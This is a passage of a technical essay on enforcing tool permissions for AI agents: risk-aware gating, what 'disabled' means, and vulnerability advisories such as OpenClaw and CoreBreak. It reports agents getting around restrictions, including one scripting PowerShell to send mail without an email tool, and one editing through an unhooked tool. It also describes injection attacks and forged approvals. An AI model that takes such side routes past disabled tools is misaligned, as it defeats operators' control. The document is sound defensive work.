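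Another possibility is that the models don't know which tools are powerful. Parkinson and colleagues reran all 544 scenarios on eight models and added a note to each tool's description with its privilege class and a cost from 1 to 10. The notes reduced premature escalation by up to 19.3 percentage points, while irrelevant notes in the same format did not reduce it. On most models, though, the notes alone mainly made the agent try the milder tools before using a stronger one. Combined with a least-privilege instruction, the notes raised the share of scenarios completed without any stronger tool from 18.8% to 51.1% in the best-performing configuration. Parkinson and colleagues recommend using the notes alongside enforcement, not in place of it.

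The best evidence for trusting the model is that Claude 4.6 Sonnet escalated too early in only about 14 of the 544 scenarios in ToolPrivBench. An operator might accept that rate for tools whose effects staff can undo. But the benchmark did not include attacks on the agents, and a model that chooses well under ordinary conditions may still follow a hostile instruction.

### Withholding a tool until it has authorization

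While tier 3 is on, the main agent has access to `delete_account` even when a customer only wants to know where her parcel is. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Suresh Babu, 2026) proposes risk-aware causal gating, which selects the tools the agent can see at each step.

Each tool has a contract that lists the facts it needs, the facts it produces, its cost, its risk level and its authorization variables. An authorization variable is a fact, such as `recipient_confirmed`, that a trusted step must establish before the agent can see a medium-risk or high-risk tool. The gate looks for the best chain of tools from the current state to the goal and takes the next tool or tools in it that are ready to run. It then applies this rule:

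**show the tool = risk is low ∨ all its authorization variables are present**

When a user asks an email agent to reply to Dana's message about the budget, the agent first sees a tool for searching emails and then one for reading them. Reading Dana's message establishes `recipient_confirmed`, which in this design must come from verified metadata, not the message text. The agent can then write a draft, and `send_email` appears only after that. If the user had asked for a summary, `send_email` would not have appeared, because a summary doesn't require it.

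When an authorization variable is missing, the gate offers the lowest-risk trusted tool that can establish it. If no tool can, for example because a person has to give approval outside the system, the gate keeps the risky tool hidden and sends a request for help.

To choose between chains, the gate gives each one a score and takes the lowest:

**score = total cost + λ × total risk**

In the experiments, each tool adds 1 to a chain's score, plus λ times its risk, which counts as 0, 1 or 4 for low, medium or high. The operator chooses λ, which sets how strongly the gate avoids risk. With λ at 2, a single high-risk tool scores 1 + 2 × 4 = 9, so the gate would instead choose a chain of eight low-risk tools that reached the same goal, because that chain scores 8.

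Iyer and Suresh Babu built a benchmark of 182 tasks with about 100 simulated tools, and ran 240 attacks against each method. The agent in the main test was a simple program that obeyed an injected instruction whenever it could see the necessary tool. In the table, "risky" means medium or high risk, and an unauthorized exposure is a risky tool that the agent can see before the tool's authorization variables are present.

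| Method of choosing visible tools | Risky tools visible per step | Unauthorized exposures per task | Attack success | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show all tools | 26.00 | 76.16 | 100% | 100% |
| Ten best keyword matches | 2.66 | 5.51 | 100% | 100% |
| Tools that could run now | 1.51 | 3.11 | 75% | 100% |
| Next tool needed, ignoring risk | 0.20 | 0.11 | 25% | 100% |
| Risk-aware gating, λ = 2 | 0.18 | 0 | 0% | 100% |
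| Risk-aware gating, λ = 0.5 | 0.15 | 0 | 0% | 89% |

With λ at 0.5, the gate sometimes selected a risky shortcut and then withheld the tool for lack of authorization, so the task failed. The researchers also tested seven language models from three developers on the 80 tasks designed to tempt an agent into using a risky tool. Attacks led to a high-risk call in 25% of trials when the filter ignored risk and in none with risk-aware gating. Every model still completed all the tasks that needed a risky tool.

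The zeros follow almost directly from the design, because an agent cannot use a tool that the harness neither shows nor runs. The 25% also depends on the benchmark, since 20 of those 80 tasks contained a dangerous shortcut. The task success is more informative, because it shows that the gate released the risky tools when the agent needed them. But the researchers wrote the tasks, risk labels and attacks themselves, and have not yet tested the method on an independent benchmark.

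They also tested an attacker who can forge an authorization variable, and attack success went back up to 25%. The shop would therefore have to establish facts such as `duplicate_charge_confirmed` from its payment records, not from a ticket. Gating also doesn't check a tool's arguments, so once `send_email` is visible, the agent may still email the wrong address.

The shop could use both gating and a ceiling, as long as the ceiling takes priority. While tier 3 is off, `issue_refund` should stay unavailable to the agent even if payment records confirm that the customer paid twice.

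### The assumption behind both controls

Both designs depend on the harness enforcing its settings. Lin and colleagues assume that an attacker cannot change the harness's code. Iyer and Suresh Babu assume that the agent can call only the tools it can see, so a request for a hidden tool fails even if it gives the correct name. The Model Context Protocol does not guarantee this, because a server may still run a tool it does not list. The experiments do not test it on a live system either, since both used simulated tools.

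When the shop's operator changes the ceiling from 3 to 2 in the settings file, the agents should lose access to `issue_refund` and `delete_account`. This happens only if the dispatcher uses the new value and checks it on every call.

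## What it means for a tool to be disabled

With the ceiling at 2, the shop's operator would say that `delete_account` is disabled, but "disabled" can describe several different changes to a system. For example, the *Configuration Reference* for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, describes two settings named `disabled_tools`. One lists the tools that Codex may not use from a particular MCP server. The other only stops Codex from suggesting certain connectors or plugins.

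The table gives six meanings of "disabled", from weakest to strongest. The last column covers the case where a valid `delete_account` call reaches the dispatcher anyway and the shop has made only the change in that row.

| Meaning of "disabled" | What the shop changes | What the call does |
|---|---|---|
| The model has an instruction not to use the tool | the agent's standing instructions | erases the account |
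| The model cannot see the tool | the list of tool definitions in the model's input | erases the account |
| The dispatcher refuses the call | the permission check | returns a denial message |
| The registry has no such tool | the registry entry | returns an "Unknown tool" error |
| The tool's credential no longer works | the tool's login to the customer database | starts the tool's code, but the database rejects the login |
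| The service refuses the action | the rights that the database gives to the agent's login | starts the tool's code and logs in, but the database refuses the deletion |

The order is approximate. For example, a registry that serves only the chat session blocks less than a permission check that covers all four entry points.

### Instructions and hidden tools

If the shop only told the agent never to delete an account, the model would often obey, but the dispatcher would still run any deletion call it made. *ADR 0004 — Per-agent tool sandboxing at registry build time* (2026) rejects this option because it relies on the model's compliance and fails against hostile prompts. The record is from nexo-rs, a framework that runs several agents in one process. The SafeHarness tests support its reasoning, since many attacks still succeeded with a safety policy in the prompt. A customer who asked for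 a deletion would probably get a polite refusal whether the tool was off or the agent had only been told not to use it.

Hiding the tool is more effective against accidental use, because the model seldom requests a tool it has never seen. Copilot CLI, GitHub's coding agent for the command line, has two settings for this. `--excluded-tools` hides the listed tools, and `--available-tools` hides every tool except those listed. GitHub's *Allowing and denying tool use* explains that hiding a forbidden tool avoids wasted interactions, because a model that can see the tool may try it and be refused.

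If the shop only hides `delete_account` from the tool list, the dispatcher can still run it for any caller that supplies the name. The tool looks disabled from outside because it is missing from the list, and the agent will probably reply that it has no such tool.

A tool can also be missing from a list by design. Pimcore, a platform for managing product data and web content, builds its agents on GitHub's Copilot SDK, which comes with its own tools. One of these, `sql`, gives each session a small scratch database. Pimcore's *Tool Security Reference* says that `sql` is always available and no agent's configuration can disable it, yet the interface that lists tools does not return it.

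### Refusal by the harness

A dispatcher that refuses the call gives real protection, whether or not the model has seen the tool. Pimcore does this with a hook, a piece of code that runs before every built-in tool. Pimcore's *Tool Security* describes how it works:

1. The hook rejects six tools that no configuration can enable. Five of them run or manage shell commands, and the sixth, `task`, starts sub-agents that would bypass the restrictions.
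2. It checks any other tool against the set that the agent's configuration permits.
3. For file tools, it also checks that the path is inside the session's permitted directories.
4. It records every denial in an audit log, with the tool's name, the session and the kind of request.

If the model invents a call to one of the six blocked tools, it receives the message "This tool is not available in the agent environment", and the operator can find the attempt in the log. If a tool were hidden but had no permission check, the call would not be refused, and the log would show no refusal.

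Pimcore's hook covers only the tools built into the SDK. Tools from MCP servers have separate controls, so the hook would not stop `delete_account` if the shop supplied it through an MCP server.

After a refusal, the model also knows that it was blocked, and it may look for another way to finish the task. In the ToolPrivBench tests, some models switched to more powerful tools after less powerful ones failed. So the wording of the refusal may matter. In Codex, developers can attach an explanation to a rule that blocks a command, and OpenAI's *Rules* recommends that the explanation suggest an alternative where appropriate. The shop's refusal could suggest leaving a note for staff.

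Nexo-rs goes further and builds each agent's registry from only the tools that agent may use. Its developers had agents with very different powers in one process. One talked to sales leads on WhatsApp, another managed a personal Telegram account, and a third held credentials for servers. They thought a check on each call would be robust, but it would still have let the model see and request forbidden tools.

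A call to a missing tool fails because the dispatcher looks up the tool's name and finds no code. *ADR 0004 — Per-agent tool sandboxing at registry build time* claims instead that hostile prompts cannot invoke the tool because the model "has no token string" for it, but a model can write any name, including one it has just read in a message. The difference matters for nexo-rs agents that serve several channels. Their base registry keeps every tool, and the framework filters it at each turn so that an agent can have fewer tools on one channel than on another. A tool that has been filtered out is blocked only if the dispatcher looks up names in the filtered set rather than the full one.

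Removing the tool also has drawbacks. If someone configures the list wrongly, the agent replies "I can't do that" and neither the user nor the developer knows why. Nexo-rs therefore has a status command that shows each agent's effective tool set, meaning the tools that would actually run. The framework also cannot grant a tool in the middle of a session. With a design like this, the shop's operator would have to start a new session to raise the ceiling from 0 to 1 after staff had approved the address clean-up.

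The shop could disable `delete_account` by removing it from a shared registry, because only the main agent may use it. For `issue_refund`, whose code the billing software also needs, the shop would have to give each caller its own registry or rely on the permission check.

### How coding agents describe denial

The documentation for four coding agents (Copilot CLI, Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI) shows how differently harnesses handle denial. Google stopped serving consumers through Gemini CLI in June 2026, but *An important update* (Lyalin and Mullen, 2026) confirmed that enterprise customers and holders of paid API keys would keep it. Google's *Policy engine* describes Gemini CLI's rules.

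| Setting | Can the model still see the tool? | What happens to a call |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot CLI, `--excluded-tools` | no | The model cannot use the tool, even if another setting allows it. |
| Copilot CLI, `--deny-tool` | it may | The program refuses the call. |
| Claude Code, deny rule for a whole tool | no | The model cannot call the tool. |
| Claude Code, deny rule with a pattern | yes | The program refuses calls that match the pattern. |
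| Gemini CLI, deny rule for a whole tool | no | The program blocks the call. |
| Gemini CLI, deny rule with an argument pattern | yes | The program blocks calls that match the pattern. |
| Codex, `forbidden` rule for a command | yes, the command tool remains | The program blocks a matching request to run outside the sandbox, without asking the user. |

The programs also resolve conflicting rules differently. In Copilot CLI, a deny rule wins even if the user has turned on `--allow-all`, and Codex applies the strictest rule that matches. In Gemini CLI, the rule with the highest priority wins, so an "allow" can override a "deny". An administrator's rule always outranks a user's, so a user's denial may have no effect.

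In Claude Code, a deny rule in any settings file overrides an allow rule in any other. But Anthropic notes an exception for mods, add-ons that can answer permission checks. A mod can approve a call that a deny rule refuses if the machine has no centrally managed settings and the session doesn't use a Team or Enterprise login. Deny rules also can't remove Claude Code's tool for ending the conversation while any other tool remains.

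Leaving a tool off an allow list does not always disable it. In Anthropic's toolkit for building agents, `allowed_tools` adds permissions. Anthropic warns that unlisted tools remain available and that, if a call to one needs approval, the outcome depends on the session's permission mode. The nexo-rs framework also has an `allowed_tools` setting, but there it is a strict limit, and the framework removes every tool that doesn't match it. If the list is empty, however, nexo-rs makes every registered tool visible, so an operator cannot disable all tools by emptying it.

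Codex also has a `destructive_enabled` setting, which allows or blocks the tools that an app's developers have labelled as destructive. If the shop's developers had labelled `issue_refund` as non-destructive, that setting would not block refunds.

### Refusal outside the harness

The shop can also stop a deletion at the customer database. If it revokes the login that `delete_account` uses, the tool's code will start, but the database will reject the login. The same login will fail in a script or any other program. This protection doesn't depend on the harness, so it works even if the dispatcher fails to enforce the ceiling.

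After revocation, a program with a different login can still delete accounts, and the tool's code can still do anything it does before contacting the database. If `delete_account` first emails the customer to confirm the closure, she will receive that email even though her account still exists. The failed deletion may look the same to the operator as an expired password.

Revoking a shared credential can also stop work that should continue. The refund code uses the shop's payment key for requests from both the agent and the billing software, so revoking the key would stop refunds for both.

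A milder measure is to keep the credential valid but take it away from the agent. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex's cloud version makes secrets available during environment setup and removes them before the agent starts work. This protects a secret only if no copy remains. If a setup script wrote it to a file the agent can read, the agent could presumably still use it.

The strongest arrangement is for the service itself to refuse the action. The shop could give the agent a database login that can read and change customer records but not delete them. Staff would keep a separate login with the right to delete, so they could still erase customers' data on request. If the agent tried to delete a record, the database would return a permission error and could record the attempt in its own log.

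This works only if the service can distinguish the agent from people with more rights. Pimcore's own MCP tools check permissions on every call, using the login of the person in the chat, so the agent can do no more than that person. But if that person is allowed to delete a record, the agent can delete it too. An administrator can also configure an agent to run as a different user, and Pimcore warns that this user may have more rights than the people chatting with it.

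### Disabling a tool and disabling an action

*Your Agent Has a Side Door*, a November 2026 post by Ben Greenberg, retells a case that Michael Forrester of Accenture described at a conference for MCP developers in Toronto. An employee wanted an agent to send an email, but the company had not given the agent an email tool. The agent wrote a script in PowerShell, a Windows automation tool, and used it to send the message through Outlook with the employee's access.

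Forrester did not consider this a security violation, because the agent used capabilities that were already on an approved machine. The employee had also asked for the email, so the agent was not acting against its user. But if the company left out the email tool to stop agents from sending email, it failed. This account shows that an agent can perform a tool's action without having the tool, but it is second-hand and covers only one case, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

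The script was an alternative route, another way to produce a disabled tool's effect. Greenberg recommends starting from the action and listing every route to it. For email, he lists the MCP tool, a shell script, a browser already signed in to webmail, and any API token in the agent's environment that can send mail. For each route, the operator should write down which identity it uses with the mail service, because that determines what the service will allow. The MCP tool might have its own identity with narrow rights, while the script and the browser have all the user's rights.

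The documentation for coding agents describes the same problem. GitHub points out that a shell command can do anything the user's account can do. In Claude Code, a rule that blocks commands beginning with `git push` doesn't match the same command with an option added before `push`. Anthropic says such a rule is not a security boundary around the program. A rule against reading a file stops the built-in file tools and some recognised commands, but not a Python script that opens the file itself. Anthropic recommends adding a sandbox, in which the operating system limits what shell commands and the programs they start can reach.

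The shop can apply Greenberg's method to `delete_account`. With the ceiling at 2, the main agent still has `run_script` and `update_record`.

| Route | Identity the database sees | Is it open? |
|---|---|---|
| `delete_account` | the tool's own login | No, if the dispatcher applies the ceiling. |
| A program run by `run_script` that connects to the database | any login the program can find | Only if the machine can reach the database and has a login with enough rights. |
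| `update_record`, used to blank out a customer's details | the tool's own login | Yes, though the order history survives and staff can usually restore the details. |
| A program run by `run_script` that sends `delete_account` to the dispatcher | the login of `delete_account` | Only if the dispatcher accepts the call despite the ceiling and the matrix. |

In the chat session, a member of staff must approve each script, which makes the second route harder to use, but only if the approver understands what the script does. The developers believe that the machine cannot reach the customer database. If they are right, that route is closed even if the approver notices nothing.

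The routes for `issue_refund` are different because the billing software is exempt from the ceiling. A script that found the billing software's credential could issue refunds even with the agent's own refund tool switched off.

### A working definition

The six meanings describe where the shop makes a change. A definition that an operator can rely on has to concern the result:

**A tier is disabled for an agent when no call to any of its tools, through any entry point, produces the tool's effect.**

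"For an agent" means that other callers may keep their permissions. The billing software can still issue refunds, but a direct request with the main agent's credential must fail. The restriction must also cover the agent's sub-agents and scheduled runs, or the agent could use them to get around it.

"No call" includes calls the model is unlikely to make, such as one that uses a tool name from an old conversation. It also includes calls already in progress. Suppose the agent requests a deletion and the harness asks a staff member to approve it. If the operator lowers the ceiling before the staff member clicks "approve", the dispatcher has to check the ceiling again and refuse the deletion.

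"The tool's effect" means the change the tool is meant to make in the world. A denial message, an "Unknown tool" error and a rejected login all satisfy the definition if the account still exists. An error message alone is not enough, because the database could delete the account and the connection could then fail before the tool reports success.

Telling the model not to use a tool can't disable it under this definition, and neither can hiding the tool if the dispatcher would still run it. Making the dispatcher refuse calls to the tool or removing the tool from the registry can disable it, provided the measure covers every entry point. Revoking the tool's credential or having the service refuse its requests can also disable it, provided the tool has no other way to make the change.

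The definition does not cover alternative routes. A stronger version does:

**An action is disabled for an agent when nothing the agent can do, with any tool or credential within its reach, produces that effect without a person's decision.**

The last four words allow the agent to ask for help. With tier 3 off, it can still leave a note asking staff to refund the customer who paid twice for her kettle. A staff member then decides whether to make the refund. Approving a script does not count as such a decision if the approver doesn't know the script issues a refund.

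The working definition is enough when the operator's concern is the tool itself. If `issue_refund` has a bug that doubles every amount, the operator needs to stop calls to that code but may not mind refunds being issued another way. The definition is also enough when each remaining tool does one narrow job and none can reproduce the disabled tool's effect. Its advantage is that the operator can list what it covers. For tier 3, two tools and four entry points make eight combinations.

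The stronger version is appropriate when the action must not happen by any route, usually because the harm would be permanent, the operator suspects that hostile text is steering the agent, or the agent still has an open-ended tool such as a shell or a signed-in browser. The operator can't meet the stronger version by checking a list of tools, because nobody can list every program that `run_script` might run.

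An operator can meet the stronger version in two practical ways. One is to remove the open-ended tools as well. For the shop, that means lowering the ceiling to 1, which also stops the agent from sending email. The other is to have the service reject the action, as Greenberg recommends for email. If the database rejects deletions from every login the agent could obtain, the operator doesn't need to predict how the agent might attempt a deletion.

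The shop should demand the stronger version for `delete_account`, since it cannot restore an erased account. If the operator wants to keep `run_script` and email, the developers have to make sure that no login within the agent's reach can delete a customer's account. The working definition is enough for `issue_refund` while the developers fix a bug, but not while they investigate an attack.

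## How the tools really available come to differ from the matrix

With the ceiling at 2, the shop's main agent should have six tools in the chat window. To find out whether it does, the shop has to compare two sets. The permitted set contains the tools that the matrix and the ceiling let a caller use at a given moment. The effective tool set contains the tools that would really run if that caller requested them. The gap consists of every tool in the effective set that is missing from the permitted set:

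**gap = effective tool set − permitted set**

If the dispatcher ignores the ceiling, the main agent can run all eight tools, three of them only after a member of staff approves. The gap is then `issue_refund` and `delete_account`, which the ceiling forbids even with approval. A tool marked "ask" is permitted only after a person has approved the call, so with the ceiling at 3, `issue_refund` would be in the gap if it ran without approval.

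To find a gap, the shop has to compare the tools' names, because the number of tools can be right even when the wrong ones are running. If a faulty update breaks `search_help` and `add_note` while the two tier 3 tools keep running, the main agent has six working tools, as the matrix and ceiling require, but two of them are the most dangerous ones the shop owns. The shop has to compare names for each caller and entry point, because the nightly job may have a gap when the chat session has none.

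### Tools added after the filter

Before version 2026.4.20, OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines, could leave a bundled tool available even though the operator's policy denied it. OSV's *GHSA-qrp5-gfw2-gxv4* (2026), an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source software, explains that OpenClaw applied the policy to its core tools and then added the bundled tools without applying the policy to them. The bundled tools came from MCP servers or from sources that use the Language Server Protocol (LSP), a standard by which programs supply editors with information about code.

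Suppose an installation has 10 core tools and 4 bundled tools, and its policy denies 3 of the core tools and 2 of the bundled ones.

| | Core tools | Bundled tools | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| Permitted on paper | 7 | 2 | 9 |
| Available in the running system | 7 | 4 | 11 |
| Gap | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The same calculation works for any numbers. Let C be the core tools, B the bundled tools and D the tools that the policy denies, and assume that no tool is both core and bundled. Then:

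- permitted set = (C ∪ B) − D
- effective tool set = (C − D) ∪ B
- gap = B ∩ D

The gap contains exactly the bundled tools that the policy denies. If an operator denies only core tools, the gap is empty and the policy appears to work. If the operator instead writes a stricter policy, an allow list that names only the seven core tools, it denies all four bundled tools and the gap grows from 2 to 4.

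According to OSV, the flaw affected tool profiles, allow and deny lists, owner-only tools, and the separate policies for sandboxes and sub-agents. It mattered only on installations with a bundled source configured and a policy that should have restricted one of its tools. OpenClaw's developers fixed it by applying the policy to the bundled tools before merging them with the core tools. The effective set becomes (C − D) ∪ (B − D), which equals the permitted set. The fix covers normal runs and compaction, in which the harness condenses a long conversation to fit the model's input.

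OSV's *CVE-2026-44998* (2026) records the same flaw under its number in CVE, the common catalogue of security vulnerabilities. GitHub's advisory, which OSV reproduces, rates the flaw's severity 4.8 out of 10. VulnCheck, which assigned the CVE number, rates it 2.3 in *OpenClaw < 2026.4.20*, partly because only GitHub's score allows for limited harm to systems beyond OpenClaw itself. Neither score accounts for what the bundled tool in a particular installation can do. If the tool only looks up function names in source code, an operator loses little when the policy fails, but a tool that writes to a database could do lasting damage.

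The flaw was possible because OpenClaw enforced its policy by filtering a set of tools, and any tools added after that step were not filtered. The shop's dispatcher is supposed to check the matrix and the ceiling on every call. If it does, it will refuse a forbidden tool however that tool got into the registry.

### Settings that the harness does not enforce

A harness may also accept a setting but not apply it. Copilot CLI lets developers define custom agents, each in a file that can include a list named `tools`. GitHub's *Custom agents configuration* describes this list as a filter on the tools available to the agent, whether built in or from MCP servers. An empty list disables every tool, while leaving out the list gives the agent every available tool.

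A user of Copilot CLI 1.0.19, from April 2026, reported in issue 2563 of GitHub's public repository for the tool that an agent used tools missing from its `tools` list. The user wanted an orchestrator, an agent that hands work to other agents and edits nothing itself. The list left out the shell and editing tools, and the agent's written instructions also prohibited them. In five attempts with increasingly strict settings, the agent still made three to nine shell calls and two to five edits each time.

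The user also quoted a statement from Copilot CLI that the list is only a constraint in the prompt. The tool calls are better evidence than the model's description of its own harness because they show which tools ran. But they come from one user with one plugin, and a mistake in the plugin's files could also explain them.

GitHub has since fixed several faults of this kind. GitHub (2026) updated a guide in July to say that, from versions 1.0.67 and 1.0.68, sub-agents at every level inherit the tool restrictions of the agent that started them. Releasebot's *Copilot CLI Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a third-party copy of GitHub's release notes, includes another fix from 25 November. Since version 1.0.117-1, sub-agents follow the tool list in their file even when the file contains no prompt. Earlier versions evidently ignored the list when the prompt was missing, even though the prompt does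 not determine which tools an agent may use. Neither change refers to issue 2563, so it is unclear whether GitHub has fixed the user's problem.

Version 1.0.115, also from November, fixed the `--available-tools` option. Before the fix, if an operator gave the option an empty value to allow no tools, Copilot CLI treated the option as missing and gave the model every tool. Programmers make this mistake easily because many languages let a program treat empty and missing values alike. The nexo-rs framework deliberately treats an empty list as a missing one.

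If the shop's developers emptied the summarizing sub-agent's list during maintenance, its permitted set would contain no tools. But with the Copilot fault, its effective set could contain all eight, including `delete_account`, and nobody reading the file would suspect it.

A harness can also lose a setting after accepting it. Before version 1.0.118-1 of GitHub's Copilot CLI, an operator who disabled two MCP servers at the same time might have found that only one stayed off. That version preserves both changes when two commands to enable or disable servers run at once. Since version 1.0.115, a server that an operator has disabled stays off when Copilot CLI reloads its configuration, even if the program could not save the choice.

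The harness might enforce a different file from the one the operator reads. When two custom agents have the same name, GitHub uses the one defined at the lowest level, so a repository's agent replaces the organisation's. A company could write a strict tool list for all its repositories, but the list would not apply in any repository that defines an agent with the same name and no list.

A user of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, reports a similar problem in *Custom modes don't disable available tools*, a post on Cursor's forum. The user created a custom mode with every tool turned off, but the model could still edit files directly. The user assumes that the toggles only add or remove instructions in the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives. That would explain the behaviour, but the user didn't test the explanation and gives no version number. Cursor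 may have changed the behaviour since.

These two user reports show that a setting may have no effect, but not how common this is. GitHub's release notes are stronger evidence, because a vendor has little reason to announce a fix for a fault that never existed.

### Rules that match only one tool's name

A harness can enforce a rule exactly as written and still leave a gap if the rule names one tool and another tool does the same work. Markus Eisele describes how this happened to him in DZone's *AI Coding Agent Guardrails* (October 2026). He wanted Bob Shell, a coding agent that can run a hook before each tool call, to change a small web application without touching its configuration. His hook allowed edits in two source code directories and rejected edits anywhere else.

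The agent changed the source code and its test as requested, and the test passed. Eisele then found in the tool calls that neither edit had gone through his hook. He had attached it using the pattern `^write_file$`, which matches only the tool `write_file`, and the agent had made both edits with `apply_diff`. Both files were in permitted directories, so the agent did no harm, but it could have edited the configuration file in the same way.

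Eisele widened the pattern to cover four editing tools: `write_file`, `apply_diff`, `insert_content` and `search_and_replace`. The wider rule at first blocked an edit it should have allowed, so he corrected the hook. He acknowledges that the rule still did not cover shell commands.

No tool was supposed to be able to change the configuration file, but five could, counting the shell. The original hook covered only one of them, and the wider pattern covered all but the shell. The shell is the hardest to deal with because a hook that compares file paths can't easily tell which files a command will change.

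File paths have the same weakness as tool names. A hook might accept any path that begins with the name of a permitted directory, but that directory may contain a symbolic link, a file that redirects to another location. If the link points to the configuration file, an edit made through the link changes that file. Eisele's hook therefore finds the location a path leads to before allowing or blocking access.

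An operator can avoid some of these gaps by writing rules for classes of tools. For example, GitHub says that the Copilot CLI option `--deny-tool=write` denies all file-writing operations. Such a rule covers `apply_diff` as well as `write_file` if the harness's developers have put both in the class. The operator depends on the developers to classify every tool correctly, and a shell command may still write a file.

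A shared name can also give an agent more access than the user meant to approve. Releasebot lists a fix from 26 November for a Copilot bug of this kind. If an MCP server had the same name as one of Copilot's built-in permission types, a user's approval of that server's tools also applied to built-in requests of that type, such as shell commands.

The shop's tiers are classes too, and blocking by tier works better than blocking by name. Suppose the developers add a tool named `send_template` that sends customers a standard email. If the operator has blocked only `send_email`, the agent can still send mail with the new tool. Lowering the ceiling to 1 blocks both tools, provided somebody has put `send_template` in tier 2.

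### Entry points that skip the check

OpenClaw's Gateway accepts requests from other programs over a network. One of its addresses let programs with a valid credential run tools directly, and the developers meant it for a restricted set of tools. GitLab's *GHSA-943q-mwmv-hhvh* (2026) reports that, before version 2026.2.14, the Gateway did not by default deny tools that start agent sessions or send messages to them, so a caller could create or control an agent.

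The same advisory also covers some clients that connected to OpenClaw through the Agent Client Protocol, which links agents to code editors. These clients could automatically approve requests for risky tools with too little human involvement. According to the advisory, the two problems together could greatly increase the damage in badly configured or exposed installations. It rates the severity at 8.8 out of 10. Version 2026.2.14 fixed both problems.

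A tool that starts sessions can give its caller many more tools than the matrix allows. The shop's billing software may use only `issue_refund`. If it could also start a session with the main agent while the ceiling was at 2, whoever held its credential could instruct that agent to use `search_help`, `read_ticket`, `add_note`, `update_record` and `send_email`, none of which needs approval. If the harness approved requests automatically, the caller would also gain `run_script`.

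Milder versions of the fault are easy to overlook. Releasebot lists a fix in version 1.0.115 of Copilot CLI for runs started with the `-p` option, which handles one prompt without an interactive session. These runs now follow a trusted repository's settings for blocked web addresses and disabled skills (packages of instructions that an agent can load). The note implies that they did not do so before, even though interactive sessions did. The shop would have the same problem if its nightly job did not read the settings that control the chat session.

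In August 2026, researchers Hedi Ingber and Aviyam Ivgi presented CoreBreak, a set of related flaws in agent software from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google and Vercel. In the affected software, the harness accepted data that looked like a model's request or a person's approval without verifying where it came from (The Hacker News, 2026). In several cases, an attacker could run a tool without the model ever running, so instructions to the model and filters on its replies had no effect.

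The flaws required quite different kinds of access:

| Software | What an attacker needed | What the software failed to verify | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, Bedrock AgentCore harness | a valid login to the service | that a tool request in the latest message came from the model | AWS changed the service by 31 July 2026 |
| Google, Agent Development Kit for Python | the ability to alter or add to a session's history | that an approval matched the tool and arguments of the original request | version 2.5.0 |
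| Google, the same kit in resumable mode, which is off by default | the ability to put function calls into a user's messages | that a function call came from the model | version 2.5.0 |
| Vercel, harness packages for Codex and OpenCode | code already running in a Linux sandbox, during a session with at least one tool on the host machine | that the program requesting the tool was the approved helper | 1.0.29 for Codex, 1.0.28 for OpenCode |

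The AWS flaw was reachable over the network, while the Vercel flaws required an attacker to already have hostile code in the sandbox, for instance through a malicious software package. Google's approval flaw is the most relevant to the shop's matrix. A developer could mark a tool as needing confirmation, which is the same as "ask", but an attacker with access to the session's history could forge the confirmation. Vercel had fixed a related weakness in June by making it harder to pass off forged approvals from a client as real. Some of the new protection, such as cryptographic signatures on approvals, works only if a developer turns it on.

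The damage in all these cases depends on what the agent's tools can do. AWS's own bulletin, *CVE-2026-18830* (2026), states that an attacker could run only the tools configured on the harness. This supports removing a dangerous tool from the registry. If the shop had used the affected AWS service and had left `delete_account` out of the harness's configuration, an attacker could not have run it this way.

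A ceiling in the dispatcher would only partly help. With the ceiling at 2, the dispatcher would refuse a forged request for `issue_refund` but accept one for `update_record`, because the matrix allows the main agent to use that tool. The attacker would choose the arguments and could redirect another customer's parcel. The matrix has no row for the shop's customers, since none of them should be able to call a tool directly. If a customer can call even a tier 1 tool, the tools really available differ from the matrix.

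AWS's fix covers only its managed service. According to Ingber and Ivgi, the same shortcut remained in the open-source Python code of Strands, a toolkit that AgentCore's harness is built on. If the latest message contains a tool request, Strands runs the tool without calling the model. In April 2026 a contributor proposed removing the shortcut, but the proposal was closed in June without being adopted. AWS instead documented the behaviour and told developers to build the message history themselves rather than from input a caller can influence. The researchers report that AWS considers this the customer's responsibility.

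That position is defensible for an application that accepts only plain text from its users and builds every message itself, because outsiders then cannot insert a tool request. But it relies on each developer to find and follow a warning in the documentation. An application that accepts structured messages from outside, or lets outsiders alter a stored conversation, is exposed to inserted tool requests even if its list of permitted tools looks sensible.

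The fixes by AWS, Google and Vercel all make the software verify a request instead of trusting its format. AWS rejects tool requests that callers supply. Google compares an approval with the request recorded in the session. Vercel's software accepts a request only if it matches a short-lived, single-use authorization for a tool and input that the model actually produced. The Hacker News notes that the advisories don't address whether anyone exploited the flaws before the fixes, and the researchers have not published their demonstration code. CoreBreak shows that several major vendors had the same kind of flaw, but not that attackers have used it to cause harm.

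### Shared registries and untiered tools

Some gaps appear without a software fault, because somebody adds a tool and nobody decides which agents should have it. Pan (2026), in *The Tool You Added For One Agent*, describes a customer-support team that built a `send_email` tool for its agent and put it in a registry shared with other teams. Six months later, a security engineer found the tool available to four more agents: a meeting-notes summarizer, a data-quality bot, an analytics assistant without a clear owner, and an unfinished prototype. None of them needed to send email, and nobody had reviewed whether they should be able to.

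Pan doesn't name the organisation, so the story is better read as an illustration than as a documented incident. But some products are designed to share tools this way. HiveMQ's *Share Resources Between Agents* describes a platform where developers register a database, an API or an MCP server once, and every agent on the network can then use it. This saves developers from repeating the set-up for each agent, but it can also give new tools to agents whose owners don't know about the registration.

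Other platforms let an operator limit which agents share a tool. In *Global tools*, the documentation for Yellow.ai's platform, a global tool attaches to every applicable agent at once, and the operator controls which agents those are. Yellow.ai recommends global tools only when most agents need them, such as a tool for passing a conversation to a person, because every agent has to consider every global tool on every turn. Following this advice also limits the harm if a tool turns out to be dangerous.

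An agent may also receive new tools that its settings don't name. A Copilot custom agent without a `tools` list gets every tool from the MCP servers configured in its own file or the repository's settings. If an administrator later adds a server to the repository's settings, the agent gains that server's tools without any edit to its own file. Similarly, an agent whose list contains `some-mcp-server/*`, which means all of that server's tools, gains any tool the server's developer adds.

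Suppose the shop's developers add a ninth tool, `merge_accounts`, which combines two records for the same customer. It erases one of the records, so it belongs in tier 3. The developers register the tool without giving it a tier or adding a column to the matrix. The matrix has four rows, so it is missing four decisions about `merge_accounts`.

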